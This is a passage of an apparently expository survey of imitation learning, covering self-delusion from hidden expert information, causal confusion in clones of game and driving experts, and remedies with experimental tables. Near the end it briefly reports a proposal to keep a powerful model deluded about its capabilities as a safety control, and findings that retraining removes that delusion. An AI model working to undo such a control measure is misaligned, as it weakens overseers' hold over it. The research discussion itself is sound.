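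Recurrence removes the conflict. A recording of 1,000 pulls by the bandit expert contains about 600 pulls of the best arm and about 100 of each other arm, which is enough to estimate the reward from every arm. If the learner picks arm 3 where the expert picked arm 1, the trainer can look up the rewards from arm 3 elsewhere in the same recording, under the same θ. The recording can then continue at the point where Ortega and colleagues argued it must stop. Their argument holds in general, and recurrence is the kind of extra assumption they said a solution would need.

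The method in the proof treats each recording as a hypothesis about the hidden variable, so nobody has to know what that variable is. For recording i, one counts how the world responded to each action, which gives an estimate p̂ᵢ(s′ | s, a) of the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. One also counts how the expert behaved in each state. When the learner acts, it weights recording i by

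∏ p̂ᵢ(next state | state, learner's action),

which is the probability of the world's responses to the learner's own actions if the hidden variable were the one behind recording i. The weight leaves out how likely the expert was to choose those actions. The learner then draws its next action from the weighted average of the recorded experts.

Behavior cloning would still converge to the conditional policy on the same endless recordings, even though they can contain enough information to learn the interventional policy. Swamy and colleagues are right about methods that match the expert's actions on the expert's own histories, but interaction isn't strictly necessary if recurrence holds.

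Recurrence is a strong assumption, and good experts violate it. Someone who always pulls the best arm never shows what rewards the other arms give, and careful drivers don't take icy bends at full speed. Recordings of more reliable experts therefore contain less information about the alternatives. The actions of reliable experts are also the most misleading when a clone repeats them.

When the recordings lack the needed coverage, Vuorio and colleagues have the learner explore the environment without an expert present. A network learns to infer the hidden variable from how the environment responds. Since the explorer doesn't know the hidden variable, training doesn't teach the network to treat the explorer's choices as evidence. The trainer then runs this network on the expert's recordings, labels each with the inferred value, and clones the expert's behavior given the label. In use, the agent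 alternates between updating its inference and acting on it.

They also outline a version that needs no practice in the real environment, because the learner explores a simulator fitted to the recordings. This version depends on the simulator's accuracy, and if no recording shows what happens at full speed on ice, the simulator's prediction is only a guess. Neither version removes ordinary distribution shift. Both assume that the hidden variable stays fixed during an episode, and Vuorio and colleagues acknowledge that this may not suit driving, where conditions can change from one stretch of road to the next.

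### When no policy can match the expert

Some imitation problems cannot be solved by any learner that lacks the expert's information. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) showed how to recognize these problems from a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. They call an expert's performance imitable if one can compute, from the recorded data, a policy that produces the expert's distribution of outcomes in every possible world that fits both the diagram and the data.

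One example comes from drone films of highway traffic. The films show where the cars are and how fast they go, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the drivers can see. In a simplified version, the recorded traffic situation and the light each take the value 0 or 1. The driver accelerates exactly when the two values match, which is always the right choice. The light is equally likely to be on or off in either situation, so the recordings show acceleration half the time in both. A clone that reproduces these frequencies perfectly is right half the time, and no policy that can't see the light can do better.

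To test for imitability, one removes the arrows leading out of the action. This leaves only the links between action and outcome that don't run through the action's effects. Prize-or-frog has one such link, from the chosen box back to θ and on to the prize. If some set of the learner's inputs blocks every such link, cloning the expert from those inputs alone matches the expert's performance. If no set does, no method can match it in every world that fits the diagram. Blocking the links means that, given the chosen inputs, the expert's choice carries no information about the outcome except through its effects. Cloning is therefore safe when the learner sees everything that influenced the expert.

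Missing information can be harmless by this test. If the tail light affected the outcome only through how people drove, a clone that couldn't see the light would still match them. Extra information can also make a clone worse, even when data is plentiful, and not only through a shortcut like the brake light on the dashboard. Suppose a car in the next lane brakes either because of the tail light or because of bad weather, and the weather also affects the outcome. When the neighbor brakes with no light showing, bad weather is the likely reason. Among recordings with a braking neighbor, a driver's reaction to the light is therefore correlated with the weather, while the clone's action isn't, because the clone can't see the light. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a clone that used the neighbor's braking missed the expert's distribution of outcomes by 0.29, against 0.002 for one that ignored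 it.

A problem that fails the test may still be solvable if the actual probabilities are favorable. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the expert chooses action 0 in 82% of cases and action 1 in the other 18%, and succeeds 82% of the time. A learner that copied these frequencies would succeed only about 70% of the time. A learner that always chose action 0 would match the expert's success rate, and it could learn to do so from recordings that include the result and the intermediate event through which the action affects it.

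*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extended the test to sequences of actions. The extended test works backwards from the last action, assuming at each step that the learner already chooses all later actions. Each action must either pass the single-action test or have no remaining influence on the outcome.

In an example that fits one of their diagrams, a trader with a private tip places a provisional order, the news becomes public, and the trader then places a final order. Only the final order affects the profit. In the recordings, the provisional order predicts the final one perfectly. A clone has no tip, so its provisional order is a guess, and basing the final order on that guess is self-delusion. If the clone uses only the public news, it does as well as the trader, even when its guess was wrong. But if the news came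 out after the final order, no policy available to the clone could match the trader.

By this standard the five-armed bandit isn't imitable, because the learner has to make the first pull without knowing what the expert knew. Swamy and colleagues get a positive result under a weaker requirement, that the learner match the expert on average in the long run, and by assuming that the history reveals the context. The graph criteria also have to cover worlds where nothing the learner sees later reflects what the expert knew.

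Both criteria require someone to supply the causal diagram, and recordings alone may not determine it. Prize-or-frog is impossible to imitate without knowing θ, but the version with the host produces the same recordings and is trivial to imitate.

### Noise that the expert can't see either

Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, an Oxford thesis that develops the airline-pricing work, offers a more general framework. It splits the hidden variables into those that the expert can see and those that no one can. The recorded action is then

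recorded action = expert's policy(state, variables only the expert sees) + noise.

In the pricing example, the expert knows about seasons and events, while fluctuating operating costs are the noise. If costs stay high for a while, they affect both the situation the expert faces and the recorded fare, and a clone will wrongly learn the resulting correlation as part of the pricing policy.

The thesis assumes that the noise at one moment is unrelated to the noise k steps earlier. The current noise then averages to zero given any history up to k steps ago, so the learner can look for a policy whose errors do the same. Econometricians call a variable used the way this older history is used an instrument. The larger k is, the less the older history reveals about the present, and the harder the policy is to estimate. The user has to supply k or an upper limit for it, because the recordings generally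 can't confirm its value.

Shao proves that the learner's total reward over T steps falls short of the expert's by at most

T² × (cεν + 2δ).

ε is the remaining training error, ν measures how weak the instrument is, c measures how much the noise disturbs behavior, and δ measures how much the history fails to reveal about what the expert saw. The bound applies to learning from fixed recordings alone, but it quickly becomes uninformative. If the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, the shortfall can't exceed T. Even with perfect training, a δ of 0.05 makes the bound no tighter than T after ten steps.

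The method also doesn't prevent self-delusion. Its target is the expert's average action given the recorded history, which is the conditional policy with the noise removed. In that history, the expert's past actions are evidence of what the expert saw. For variables that the expert can see, the method does nothing to stop a learner from treating its own earlier actions as the expert's. The expert in prize-or-frog knows where the prize is, so by the thesis's own division, θ is one of these variables. Shao instead classes the hidden variable in Ortega and colleagues' work as noise that the expert can't see, which the method would correct.

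## Experiments on self-delusion in small artificial tasks

The proofs so far concern learners that fit their data perfectly. Several teams have also run experiments in which they withheld some of the expert's information from the clone. Because the teams knew exactly what information the expert had, they could more easily tell self-delusion from ordinary bad training.

### Unreliable experts and misleading feedback

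Swamy and colleagues varied two kinds of noise in the five-armed bandit from Ortega and colleagues. The expert pulls the correct arm with probability 1 − ε_exp and otherwise picks one of the other four at random. After each pull, the player sees a plus sign if the arm was correct and a minus sign if it wasn't, but the sign flips with probability ε_obs. The original bandit corresponds to ε_exp = 0.4 and ε_obs = 0.25. For each combination of settings, the team ran 100 trials of 2,000 pulls and checked whether the learner still made more mistakes than the expert at the end.

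Both learners in these experiments calculated exact probabilities; neither was a trained network. They differed only in whether they counted their own pulls as evidence. The learner that counted them represents off-policy methods such as behavior cloning, and the other represents on-policy methods. The results therefore show what perfect training would produce, but not whether a real network would achieve it.

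The on-policy learner matched the expert at every setting except ε_obs = 0.5, where the signs are coin flips and carry no information. The off-policy learner matched the expert at some settings and failed at others, and a small change in either kind of noise could make it fail. In a failing case that Swamy and colleagues plot, it picks an arm at random and stays with it through 2,000 steps of feedback. It succeeds in a fifth of the trials because one arm in five is correct.

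The log-odds calculation for the original bandit also shows where the tipping point should be. For ε_obs below 0.5, a pull is stronger evidence than a sign, and a false conviction grows, if

(1 − ε_exp) / (ε_exp / 4) > (1 − ε_obs) / ε_obs.

The following table gives the tipping point for four experts.

| How often the expert errs | Strength of a pull as evidence (likelihood ratio) | Share of misleading signs above which a false conviction grows |
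|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 | 2.7% |
| 20% | 16 | 5.9% |
| 40% | 6 | 14.3% |
| 60% | 2.7 | 27.3% |

With an expert who errs 20% of the time, a clone would eventually recover if 5% of the signs were misleading, but could get stuck permanently if 7% were. Above the threshold between these two values, the share of trials that get stuck may still rise gradually. Swamy and colleagues' plot wouldn't show a gradual rise, because it marks each setting only as a success or a failure.

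The second column shows why a noisier expert helps. A clone that misreads its own pulls is misled less by each one when the expert is noisier. Swamy and colleagues explain the same result in terms of coverage. An expert who makes frequent mistakes produces recordings that look more like a learner's own runs, and Spencer and colleagues had shown that cloning works if no run is much more likely under the learner than under the expert. But a noisy expert is also easier to match. To match the expert in the last row, a clone needs to be right only 40% of the time.

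Another way to make the expert's actions less revealing is to give the expert less information. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) had people play two maze games while seeing only their immediate surroundings, so that they had to explore. The clones saw the whole maze. After training on 200 levels, with 20 recorded games for each, these clones did better on new levels than clones of players who had seen the whole maze. The paper also proves a bound on the clone's shortfall in which one term grows with √(I/m), where I is the information the expert has about the particular task and m is the number of tasks demonstrated. The experiment doesn't test self-delusion, since the clone saw more than the expert did, but it suggests that clones can generalize better when the expert knows less.

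### Running at an unknown speed

Swamy and colleagues trained networks on two running tasks in a physics simulator. A two-legged runner (HalfCheetah) and a four-legged one (Ant) earn points for keeping to a target speed, which changes from run to run. The expert receives the target speed as input. The HalfCheetah learner receives only a signal of whether it is running too fast or too slowly, and the Ant learner receives nothing about the target until step 200, when it receives the target itself. Each step earns at most 1 point, and a run lasts up to 1,000 steps. The experts averaged 560 points on HalfCheetah and 300 on Ant.

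The clones learned from 25 recorded runs. Some saw only the current state, while others saw the last five states and the four actions between them. On both tasks, the clones with the longer history scored lower, although the history gave them more clues about the target. DAgger learners, which can query the expert, did not have such a sharp drop in score. With enough time, the history even helped these learners predict the expert's actions.

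Self-delusion would produce this pattern, but so could a shortage of data. The DAgger learners trained on the same 25 runs as the clones plus nine further rounds, each adding 20 runs on HalfCheetah or 25 on Ant, which gave them roughly eight to ten times as many runs. Vuorio and colleagues repeated the HalfCheetah experiment with unlimited expert data and found that plain cloning did as well as DAgger. They suggest that the original gap may have come from ordinary distribution shift. To produce a gap, they had to make the too-fast-or-too-slow signal random 20% of the time. This fits the bandit results, since a clone with a reliable signal has little need to infer the target from actions.

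### Learning the hidden variable by practice

Vuorio and colleagues also tested whether a trained network behaves like the conditional policy. They trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, to imitate the expert on the original bandit. They generated new expert episodes of 100 pulls for every training update, so a shortage of data couldn't explain a failure. On the expert's recordings, the clone gave the best arm nearly the same probability as the exact conditional policy did. When the clone chose the arms itself, it still tracked the conditional policy and did much worse than the expert, so ordinary training had produced the predicted delusion.

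Their alternative method, described earlier, learns to infer the hidden variable from practice and then clones the expert given the inferred value. In the experiments, the practice runs came from the current imitation policy. An encoder network estimates the hidden variable from the run so far, as a list of numbers with a margin of uncertainty. A second network predicts the next state from the current state, the action and this estimate. Training rewards estimates that make these predictions accurate and penalizes changes in the estimate from one step to the next.

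On the bandit, this learner closely matched the exact interventional policy, both on the expert's recordings and when it chose the arms itself. It needed the additional practice data and more training steps than plain cloning.

The team then used more complex tasks to compare the method with DAgger, GAIL, and plain cloning with a memory. GAIL is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the expert's behavior and trains an agent to earn it. In GAIL, a network learns to distinguish the expert's behavior from the learner's, and the learner earns reward for behavior that the network classifies as the expert's.

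| Task | What only the expert knows | Noise | New method | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) | Whether the controls of the left and right engines are swapped | A random action replaces the chosen one 15% of the time | Matched DAgger | Better than plain cloning, worse than the new method |
| Running at a target speed (HalfCheetah) | The target speed | The speed signal is random 20% of the time | Matched DAgger | Worse than plain cloning |
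| Running to a goal (Ant) | The exact position of the goal | Readings of the goal's distance and direction are slightly off | Came close to DAgger | Worse than plain cloning |

Plain cloning did much worse than the new method on all three tasks. It also did much worse than a clone that could see the hidden variable, but this is weaker evidence of self-delusion, because any learner without the variable is at a disadvantage. DAgger's success is ambiguous too, because the expert's corrections also repair distribution shift. The new method receives no corrections and copies the same kind of expert data as the plain clone, so most of its advantage probably comes from better inference about the hidden variable. Some of it could also come from practice helping the encoder cope with situations that the expert never reached.

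Swamy and colleagues' theorem shows that methods like GAIL can match the expert in the long run, but GAIL fell short in these experiments even with four times as much data per training step. On the bandit, it failed because the expert randomizes its pulls, while some fixed choice of arm always maximizes GAIL's learned reward. GAIL can therefore maximize that reward without reproducing the expert's mixture.

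### A padlock with five unknown switches

Douglas and colleagues asked whether a model can unlearn its delusion by training on its own games, without an expert to consult. In their game, a player flips one switch per turn to set a padlock's 15 switches to a secret code. Ten switches have the same correct setting in every game. The correct settings of the other five change at random, and only the expert knows them. The expert flips exactly the switches that are wrong, so it needs at most 15 moves.

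A small transformer learned to predict recordings of the expert's games, including the final marker showing that the lock has opened. It could learn the ten fixed switch settings but not the five random ones. In the recordings, whenever the expert flips one of the five random switches, it ends up in the right position. A model that has flipped all five should therefore be almost certain that the lock will open, even though its own flips were guesses.

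The team then let the model play, labeled each game a success or a failure, and trained it further on these games. They measured two things before and after the retraining.

| | Delusion measure | Games in which the model found the code |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the expert's games | 1.386 | 16.3% |
| Retrained on its own games | 0.177 | 17.1% |
| Trained only on random play | – | 0.05% |

The delusion measure compares the model's predicted probability that the lock is about to open with the true probability. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (D_KL), which is zero if two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. A model that was certain the lock would open when the true probability was one in four would score ln 4, or about 1.386. Retraining cut the measure to about an eighth, but the model opened barely more locks than before.

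These results are compatible because the measure concerns the model's predictions, while the success rate depends on its actions. The model learned from retraining that its flips often fail, but it couldn't learn the code of the next lock. Similarly, a player in prize-or-frog who learns that the prize is only 50% likely still finds it half the time.

A better prediction could have improved the play if it had made the model keep searching. Douglas and colleagues count the combinations for a smaller lock with three unknown switches. A player who flips them one after another sees 4 of the 8 combinations, including the one the lock started in. With five unknown switches, the same count gives 6 of 32, or 18.75%, so both versions of the model did slightly worse than a player who makes one such pass. A player with enough turns could go through all 32 combinations in 31 flips. The retrained model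 apparently learned to predict a lower chance of the lock opening but made little use of that prediction in its play.

The bottom row shows that the expert's recordings still helped, because they taught the model the ten fixed settings. Douglas and colleagues conclude that it's efficient to learn a task's structure from an expert first and remove the delusion afterwards. They prove that retraining works in the simplest case, with one hidden fact and one action. The model's actions in its own games don't depend on the hidden fact, so the frequencies recorded in those games are the interventional ones. The proof requires real outcomes and a hidden fact drawn anew for each game.

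### Expecting a worse player to take over

The other failure in the same paper, predictor-policy incoherence, can occur even if nobody has secret information. The model is wrong about who will make the later moves, rather than about a fact that the expert knew, as in self-delusion.

In the three-cards game described earlier, playing three diamonds always wins, and opening with a heart wins half the time. The model trained on random players opens with a diamond in only 1/3 of games, because it chooses its first card as though a random player would finish the game. The random players themselves open with a diamond in 1/2 of games.

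Retraining the model on its own games corrects its opening move, because the games now reflect how well this model does after a diamond. The model wins every game it opens with a diamond and half the games it opens with a heart, so each round of retraining doubles the odds that it opens with a diamond.

| Player | Opens with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model conditioned on winning | 1/3 | 2/3 |
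| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

The failure gets worse if a plan needs more good moves in a row. If winning took ten diamonds instead of three, random players who opened with a diamond would win one game in 512. The conditioned model would then open with a diamond in one game out of 257, and it would need eight rounds of retraining to do so half the time. A model with this problem looks overcautious because it avoids plans that it could carry out successfully.

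Douglas and colleagues define the failure for any policy π. Let G(π) be the policy that results from conditioning π on success, which amounts to keeping only its successful runs and imitating those. The incoherence of π is

κ(π) = Σ D_KL(G(π)(a | s) ‖ π(a | s)),

where the sum runs over all states s. It is zero if conditioning on success no longer changes the policy. The team proved that repeated retraining brings the policy to an optimal one and the incoherence to zero, provided that the original policy gives every action some chance in every state. The theorem covers finite games in which the player sees the full state and either succeeds or fails at the end.

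For a game with a single move, the proof is one line. After k rounds, the probability of action a is proportional to

π₀(a) × P(success | a)^k,

so any action with a lower chance of success than the best one eventually disappears. Equally good actions keep their original proportions. For longer games, the proof works backwards. The last moves improve regardless of how the game began, and once the later play is nearly optimal, each opening's success rate reflects what the opening is really worth.

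The theorem describes only the limit, so incoherence can rise before reaching it. In the card game, the opening move's contribution to κ rises from 0.057 for the random players to 0.059 for the first conditioned model, and then falls.

The team trained a network with 2.68 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, each labeled with its result. The network was then conditioned on winning and played against an opponent who moved at random. The team then retrained it twice on 10,000 of its own games. Scores count a win as 1 and a draw as 1/2, and are averaged over four repetitions of the experiment.

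| Model conditioned on winning | Score moving first | Score moving second | Divergence moving first | Divergence moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.713 | 0.615 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.823 | 0.678 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.833 | 0.683 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The divergence columns estimate incoherence by comparing the model's moves when conditioned on winning with its moves without that condition. The scores improved, mostly in the first round. They improved even in games where the model moved second, although it always moved first in its retraining games. But the divergence fell and then rose again, and for the first player it ended slightly above where it started. Douglas and colleagues had pointed out that their theory guarantees greater coherence only in the limit, so this doesn't refute it. But it is still unclear why the model got better.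 Practice against a weak opponent could have helped in other ways, and a perfect player would never lose.

Developers already train language models on their own outputs to make them better assistants, and Douglas and colleagues suggest that part of the benefit may come from removing these two failures. They also suggest leaving the failures in place as a safety measure, so that a powerful model stays mistaken about what it can achieve. Their results count against relying on this, since modest further training on the model's own games removed most of the measured delusion.

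### From small tasks to large models

The experiments show that self-delusion happens in trained networks and that more expert data doesn't fix it. They don't show how common it is, because the researchers chose conditions that bring it out. Vuorio and colleagues' HalfCheetah clone worked well until they made its speed signal less reliable. Whether a large model has the same problem depends on how much its experts knew that the model can't observe, and on how quickly its observations make up for the missing information. Nobody can determine either quantity from a dataset of web pages or robot recordings.

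Large networks may also differ from the ideal learners assumed in the calculations. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested transformers of the kind that Lee and colleagues trained on bandits for two properties of an exact Bayesian learner. On these bandits, such a learner's choice probabilities don't depend on the order of past pulls and rewards. They also stay the same on average when the record is extended with pulls and rewards drawn from the learner's own predictions, since it learns nothing from them. The transformers consistently failed the first test, and versions that could also predict rewards failed the second, even where their decisions closely tracked Thompson sampling. The exact tipping points in the bandit may therefore be slightly wrong for real networks. Passing the second test wouldn't rule out self-delusion, because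 a conditioning clone is consistent with its own predictions and goes wrong once the rewards come from the environment.

Measurements on larger systems have so far been less specific. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) compared the histories of language models that fix software with those of the expert model they had learned to imitate. The researchers converted each history to a list of numbers and measured how far apart the two groups were at each turn. The gap widened as the runs went on. Self-delusion would produce such a gap, but so would small mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations. Separating these causes would require knowing what information the expert had at each step and checking whether the imitating model acts as though it had the same information.

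## Experiments on causal confusion in games and simulated driving

Experimenters can demonstrate causal confusion by training two clones on the same recordings and showing one of them extra information. If the clone that sees more acts worse, missing information can't be the reason. Demonstrations of self-delusion instead hide something from the clone that the expert could see.

### A number on the screen

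De Haan and colleagues explain the problem with a causal diagram. The state of the world and the expert's action at one moment together produce everything visible at the next. Some of what is visible, such as a pedestrian, influences the expert's next action, while other things, such as the brake light on the dashboard, don't. The light is still a good predictor of braking because the earlier state and action, written Z = (Xₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁), are a common cause of the light and the next action. The light is on because the driver was braking a moment ago, and the pedestrian she braked for is usually still there, so she is likely to keep braking.

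An image classifier can often rely on a correlation like this, because new photographs have it too. The correlation stops being reliable once the clone drives, because the clone's own actions then replace the expert's in Z and the light shows only whether the clone was braking.

The team tested this on five tasks: MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning. In one version of each task, the clone's input included the expert's previous action. In MountainCar and Hopper, the action was added to the numbers describing the state, and in the Atari games it appeared as a small white numeral on the screen. In the other version, random noise replaced the action in MountainCar and Hopper, and the Atari screens had no numeral.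 The two clones for each task had the same network design and learned from the same recordings.

All the clones reached almost zero error on recordings held back from training. The scores of clones that couldn't see the previous action approached the expert's as the number of recordings grew, while clones that could see it needed many more recordings to get close or never did. The Pong result is the most informative because the clone that saw the numeral showing the previous action had the lower error on held-out recordings but still earned less reward in play. So the numeral hadn't made the expert's recorded actions harder to predict, and the clone hadn't merely memorized its training games.

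The setup is artificial because, as *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* points out, de Haan's team added the previous action by hand in every experiment. But the effect also appears outside those five tasks. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on 15 Atari games with human players as the experts. Plain clones scored lower in all 15 games when the numeral was visible, with drops ranging from about 1% in Freeway to 64% in DemonAttack.

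### Searching for the inputs that matter

De Haan's team found on MountainCar that a standard check could not identify the true causes of the expert's actions from recordings alone. The check measures whether an input still carries information about the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. On their own, the two inputs that the expert used shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with its action, and the irrelevant previous action shared 0.654. Given the previous state and action, these figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so the irrelevant input scored slightly higher than the true causes. The check fails because the car's previous position, speed and action exactly determine its current position and speed. The current state therefore adds no information once the past is known, even though the expert is responding to the current state.

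The team's cure therefore requires acting in the environment or questioning the expert. It begins by training one network to imitate the expert from every possible subset of the inputs. For each training example, the software draws a random string G of ones and zeros, one digit per input, and multiplies the inputs X by it, so that the inputs with a zero vanish. The network also receives G itself, because otherwise it couldn't tell a hidden input from one that happens to be zero. Training minimizes the average over G of

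ℓ(f(X ⊙ G, G), A),

where f is the network, ⊙ multiplies digit by digit, A is the expert's action and ℓ is the prediction error. Afterwards, each choice of G gives a policy that uses only the selected inputs. Hopper's 14 inputs allow 16,384 subsets, and the 30 numbers that describe a Pong screen allow about a billion.

The next stage searches for the right subset by playing. The software draws a subset, plays one episode with it and records the total reward. It then fits a linear regression to all the rewards so far, with one weight wᵢ for each input, and draws the next subset with probability proportional to exp(Σ wᵢGᵢ). An input that tends to lower the reward gets a low weight and soon stops being drawn. Because the regression has only one weight per input, the search doesn't have to try a billion subsets, but it could miss inputs that are useful only in combination.

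In another version, the expert answers questions instead. The team runs the mixture of policies, finds the situations where policies with different inputs disagree most, and asks the expert what it would do there. The team then selects the subsets of inputs whose policies best match the expert's answers.

On MountainCar and Hopper, the method identified the true causes by playing tens of episodes, and its reward came close to that of a clone that never received the previous action as input. GAIL, the adversarial imitation method, was immune to causal confusion, learning about equally well with and without the previous action, but it needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. The version with expert queries also needed fewer queries than DAgger, which took hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. Queries were ineffective in the Atari games,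 and the team suspects this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

The search only makes sense if each input is either a cause or a distraction. Pixels don't meet this requirement, so for the Atari games the team first trained a network to compress the screen into 30 or 50 numbers, each meant to capture a separate feature. The compression reduced the reward somewhat even without the numeral. Measured against that lower reward, the search recovered everything lost to the numeral in Pong and UpNDown and part of the loss in Enduro. In Pong, it kept the ball and paddles and discarded the numeral. To test the requirement directly, the team replaced MountainCar's three inputs with three mixtures of them. The score fell from −137 to −145 after 30 episodes, and from −140 to −165 after 20 expert queries.

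The more successful version also needs the total reward of each episode, which pure imitation doesn't have. It selects the inputs that earn reward, which may not be the ones the expert used if the expert had pointless habits. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) use no rewards and don't query the expert during training. They start the expert from randomly chosen states. For each observed feature, they look for a part of the starting state that is statistically linked to both the feature and the expert's actions over the next few steps. If they find none, they hide the feature from the clone. They prove that this never hides a true cause, provided, among other things, that irrelevant features don't influence the expert. The method again requires separable features, and they tested it on two small control tasks.

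### Driving with a record of the past

Engineers had noticed the symptoms of causal confusion before the problem had a name. In the mid-2000s, Muller and colleagues trained a network to steer an off-road robot around obstacles, and Spencer and colleagues credit them with first noting how strongly past steering predicts present steering. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale had similar trouble with the car's past positions in ChauffeurNet, a driving network they described in 2018. They dropped these positions from half of the training examples so that the network had to learn to use other cues. According to de Haan and colleagues, access to history made the clones in both projects worse, but neither team looked for a causal explanation. When de Haan's team tried random dropping on its own tasks, it helped on MountainCar and Hopper, though less than the search did, and on only one of the three Atari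 games, UpNDown.

The clearest figures on driving come from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019), although the project had a different purpose. The team trained clones to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with the game's own navigation system as the expert. The clones saw a dashboard camera view and an overhead drawing of nearby cars and pedestrians. In one version, the drawing also showed the path the car had just taken. The team tested both versions in eight places absent from the training data. Whenever the car was stuck for 30 seconds, the game's driver took over, which counted as an intervention.

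| | Without the past path | With the past path |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.989 | 0.834 |
| Average distance between interventions | 268.95 | 144.92 |
| Interventions per 100 meters | 1.30 | 2.94 |
| Collisions per 100 meters | 3.38 | 6.49 |

Perplexity here means the average negative log of the probability that the clone gave to the expert's action. If the logarithms are natural, the clone with the past path gave the expert's action a typical probability of 43%, compared with 37% for the clone without it. But the clone with the past path drove about half as far between interventions and collided almost twice as often.

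Collisions varied widely from run to run, with standard deviations of 2.55 and 5.72. The distances also don't match the intervention rates, since 1.30 interventions per 100 meters would mean one about every 77 meters. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing the two clones than as absolute measurements. The comparison held up when the drawing always had north at the top instead of the direction of travel. In that version, adding the past path cut the distance from 235.85 to 96.70 and raised collisions from 2.46 to 6.60.

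Wang and colleagues blame overfitting to the expert's data. Ordinary overfitting would have increased the error on held-out recordings, but that error fell. The training data also included recoveries from random disturbances, which the team introduced every 30 seconds to prepare the clones for unfamiliar situations. De Haan and colleagues cite the result as strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic settings.

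In another of Wang's comparisons, adding a road map to the drawing also made the car drive worse, with a distance of 218.94 and 4.12 collisions. But the map slightly increased the perplexity, to 1.010, so the clone hadn't found a shortcut for predicting the expert. Extra information can make driving worse for many reasons, and causal confusion is a more likely explanation when the clone also predicts the expert better.

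### Cars that stay stopped

A car's current speed can cause the same problem as its past path. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained clones in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Each clone received a camera image, an instruction such as "turn left" and the car's speed, which a single image can't show. In the recordings, a car standing at a red light is nearly always still standing a moment later. The clones learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so after stopping they sometimes failed to start again. The team called this the inertia problem and attributed a failed run to it if the car had stood still without using the throttle for at least the last 8 seconds before time ran out.

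They also introduced a test called NoCrash, with 25 routes through a town that is empty or has regular or dense traffic. A run succeeds if the car arrives in time without a serious collision. To reduce inertia, they trained the part of the network that processes images to predict the car's speed as well. This part then has to detect visible signs of how fast the car should be going, such as a clear road or a green light, and the network depends less on the speed reading. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

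| Traffic | Familiar town and weather: plain clone | With speed prediction | New town and weather: plain clone | With speed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 92 | 97 | 66 | 90 |
| Regular | 72 | 83 | 54 | 56 |
| Dense | 28 | 42 | 13 | 24 |

Most failures in dense traffic are collisions, so the improvement doesn't measure inertia alone. Codevilla and colleagues saw some cars get stuck even with speed prediction.

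They also trained clones on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. The share of runs that failed through inertia rose with the amount of data, and 10 hours gave the best results in most conditions. They attribute this to the fact that further hours of ordinary driving add a lot of cruising and waiting but few of the rarer events. By the same reasoning, more data removes a shortcut only if it contains enough cases where the shortcut fails, which here are the moments when a stopped car sets off. Chance also strongly affected the results. Two networks that differed only in their random starting point failed in different ways, one by hitting other cars and the other by stopping too much.

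Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, addressed inertia more directly. The first stage of their network, trained on labels in the data, predicts whether the car should stop for a traffic light, a pedestrian or another vehicle. A later stage uses this prediction to choose the steering, throttle and brake. In the empty town, adding the first stage cut inertia failures from 17% of runs to 1% in familiar weather and from 40% to 8% in new weather. Even without that stage, heavier traffic reduced inertia in new weather. The team suggests that the movement of other cars can prompt a stationary clone to start moving again.

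They then inspected 50 runs in which the improved car still got stuck at traffic lights. They compared the image features that the network attended to when the light was green with features from the training data. In 56% of these cases the closest matches contained a red light, and in another 18% a pedestrian crossing the road. The network computes these features from the image alone, so the car's low speed couldn't have distorted them, and the car had apparently misread the scene. These failures remained after the remedy, so they can't be used to estimate how many of the original ones were vision errors. But the 8-second rule counts a car that mistakes a green light for red the same as one that ignores a green light.

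### Hiding the previous action

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* tested clones on six simulated robots. The clones saw the positions of the joints but not their velocities, so they needed at least two successive observations to estimate how fast a joint was moving. Those observations also revealed the previous action.

To detect copying, the team trained a small network to predict each action from the nine actions before it. On every robot, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. On Hopper, for example, the squared error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert. The more predictable a clone was compared with its expert, the less reward it tended to earn. Failure could itself cause some of this predictability, because a robot that has fallen over and lies still is also easy to predict. But the individual failures look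 like copying. A two-legged walker's right knee kept repeating its last movement until the robot fell, and some clones controlling the running robot HalfCheetah never started to move.

The remedy divides the clone into an encoder E, which turns the observations into a list of features e, and a decoder F, which turns the features into an action. A third network, the adversary D, tries to recover the previous action from the features, while the encoder learns to make this difficult. Removing every trace of the previous action would go too far, since the expert really does often continue what it was doing. The team therefore also gives D the correct next action. D then has to look for information about the previous action that the next action doesn't already contain, and the encoder has no reason to remove anything else. Training solves

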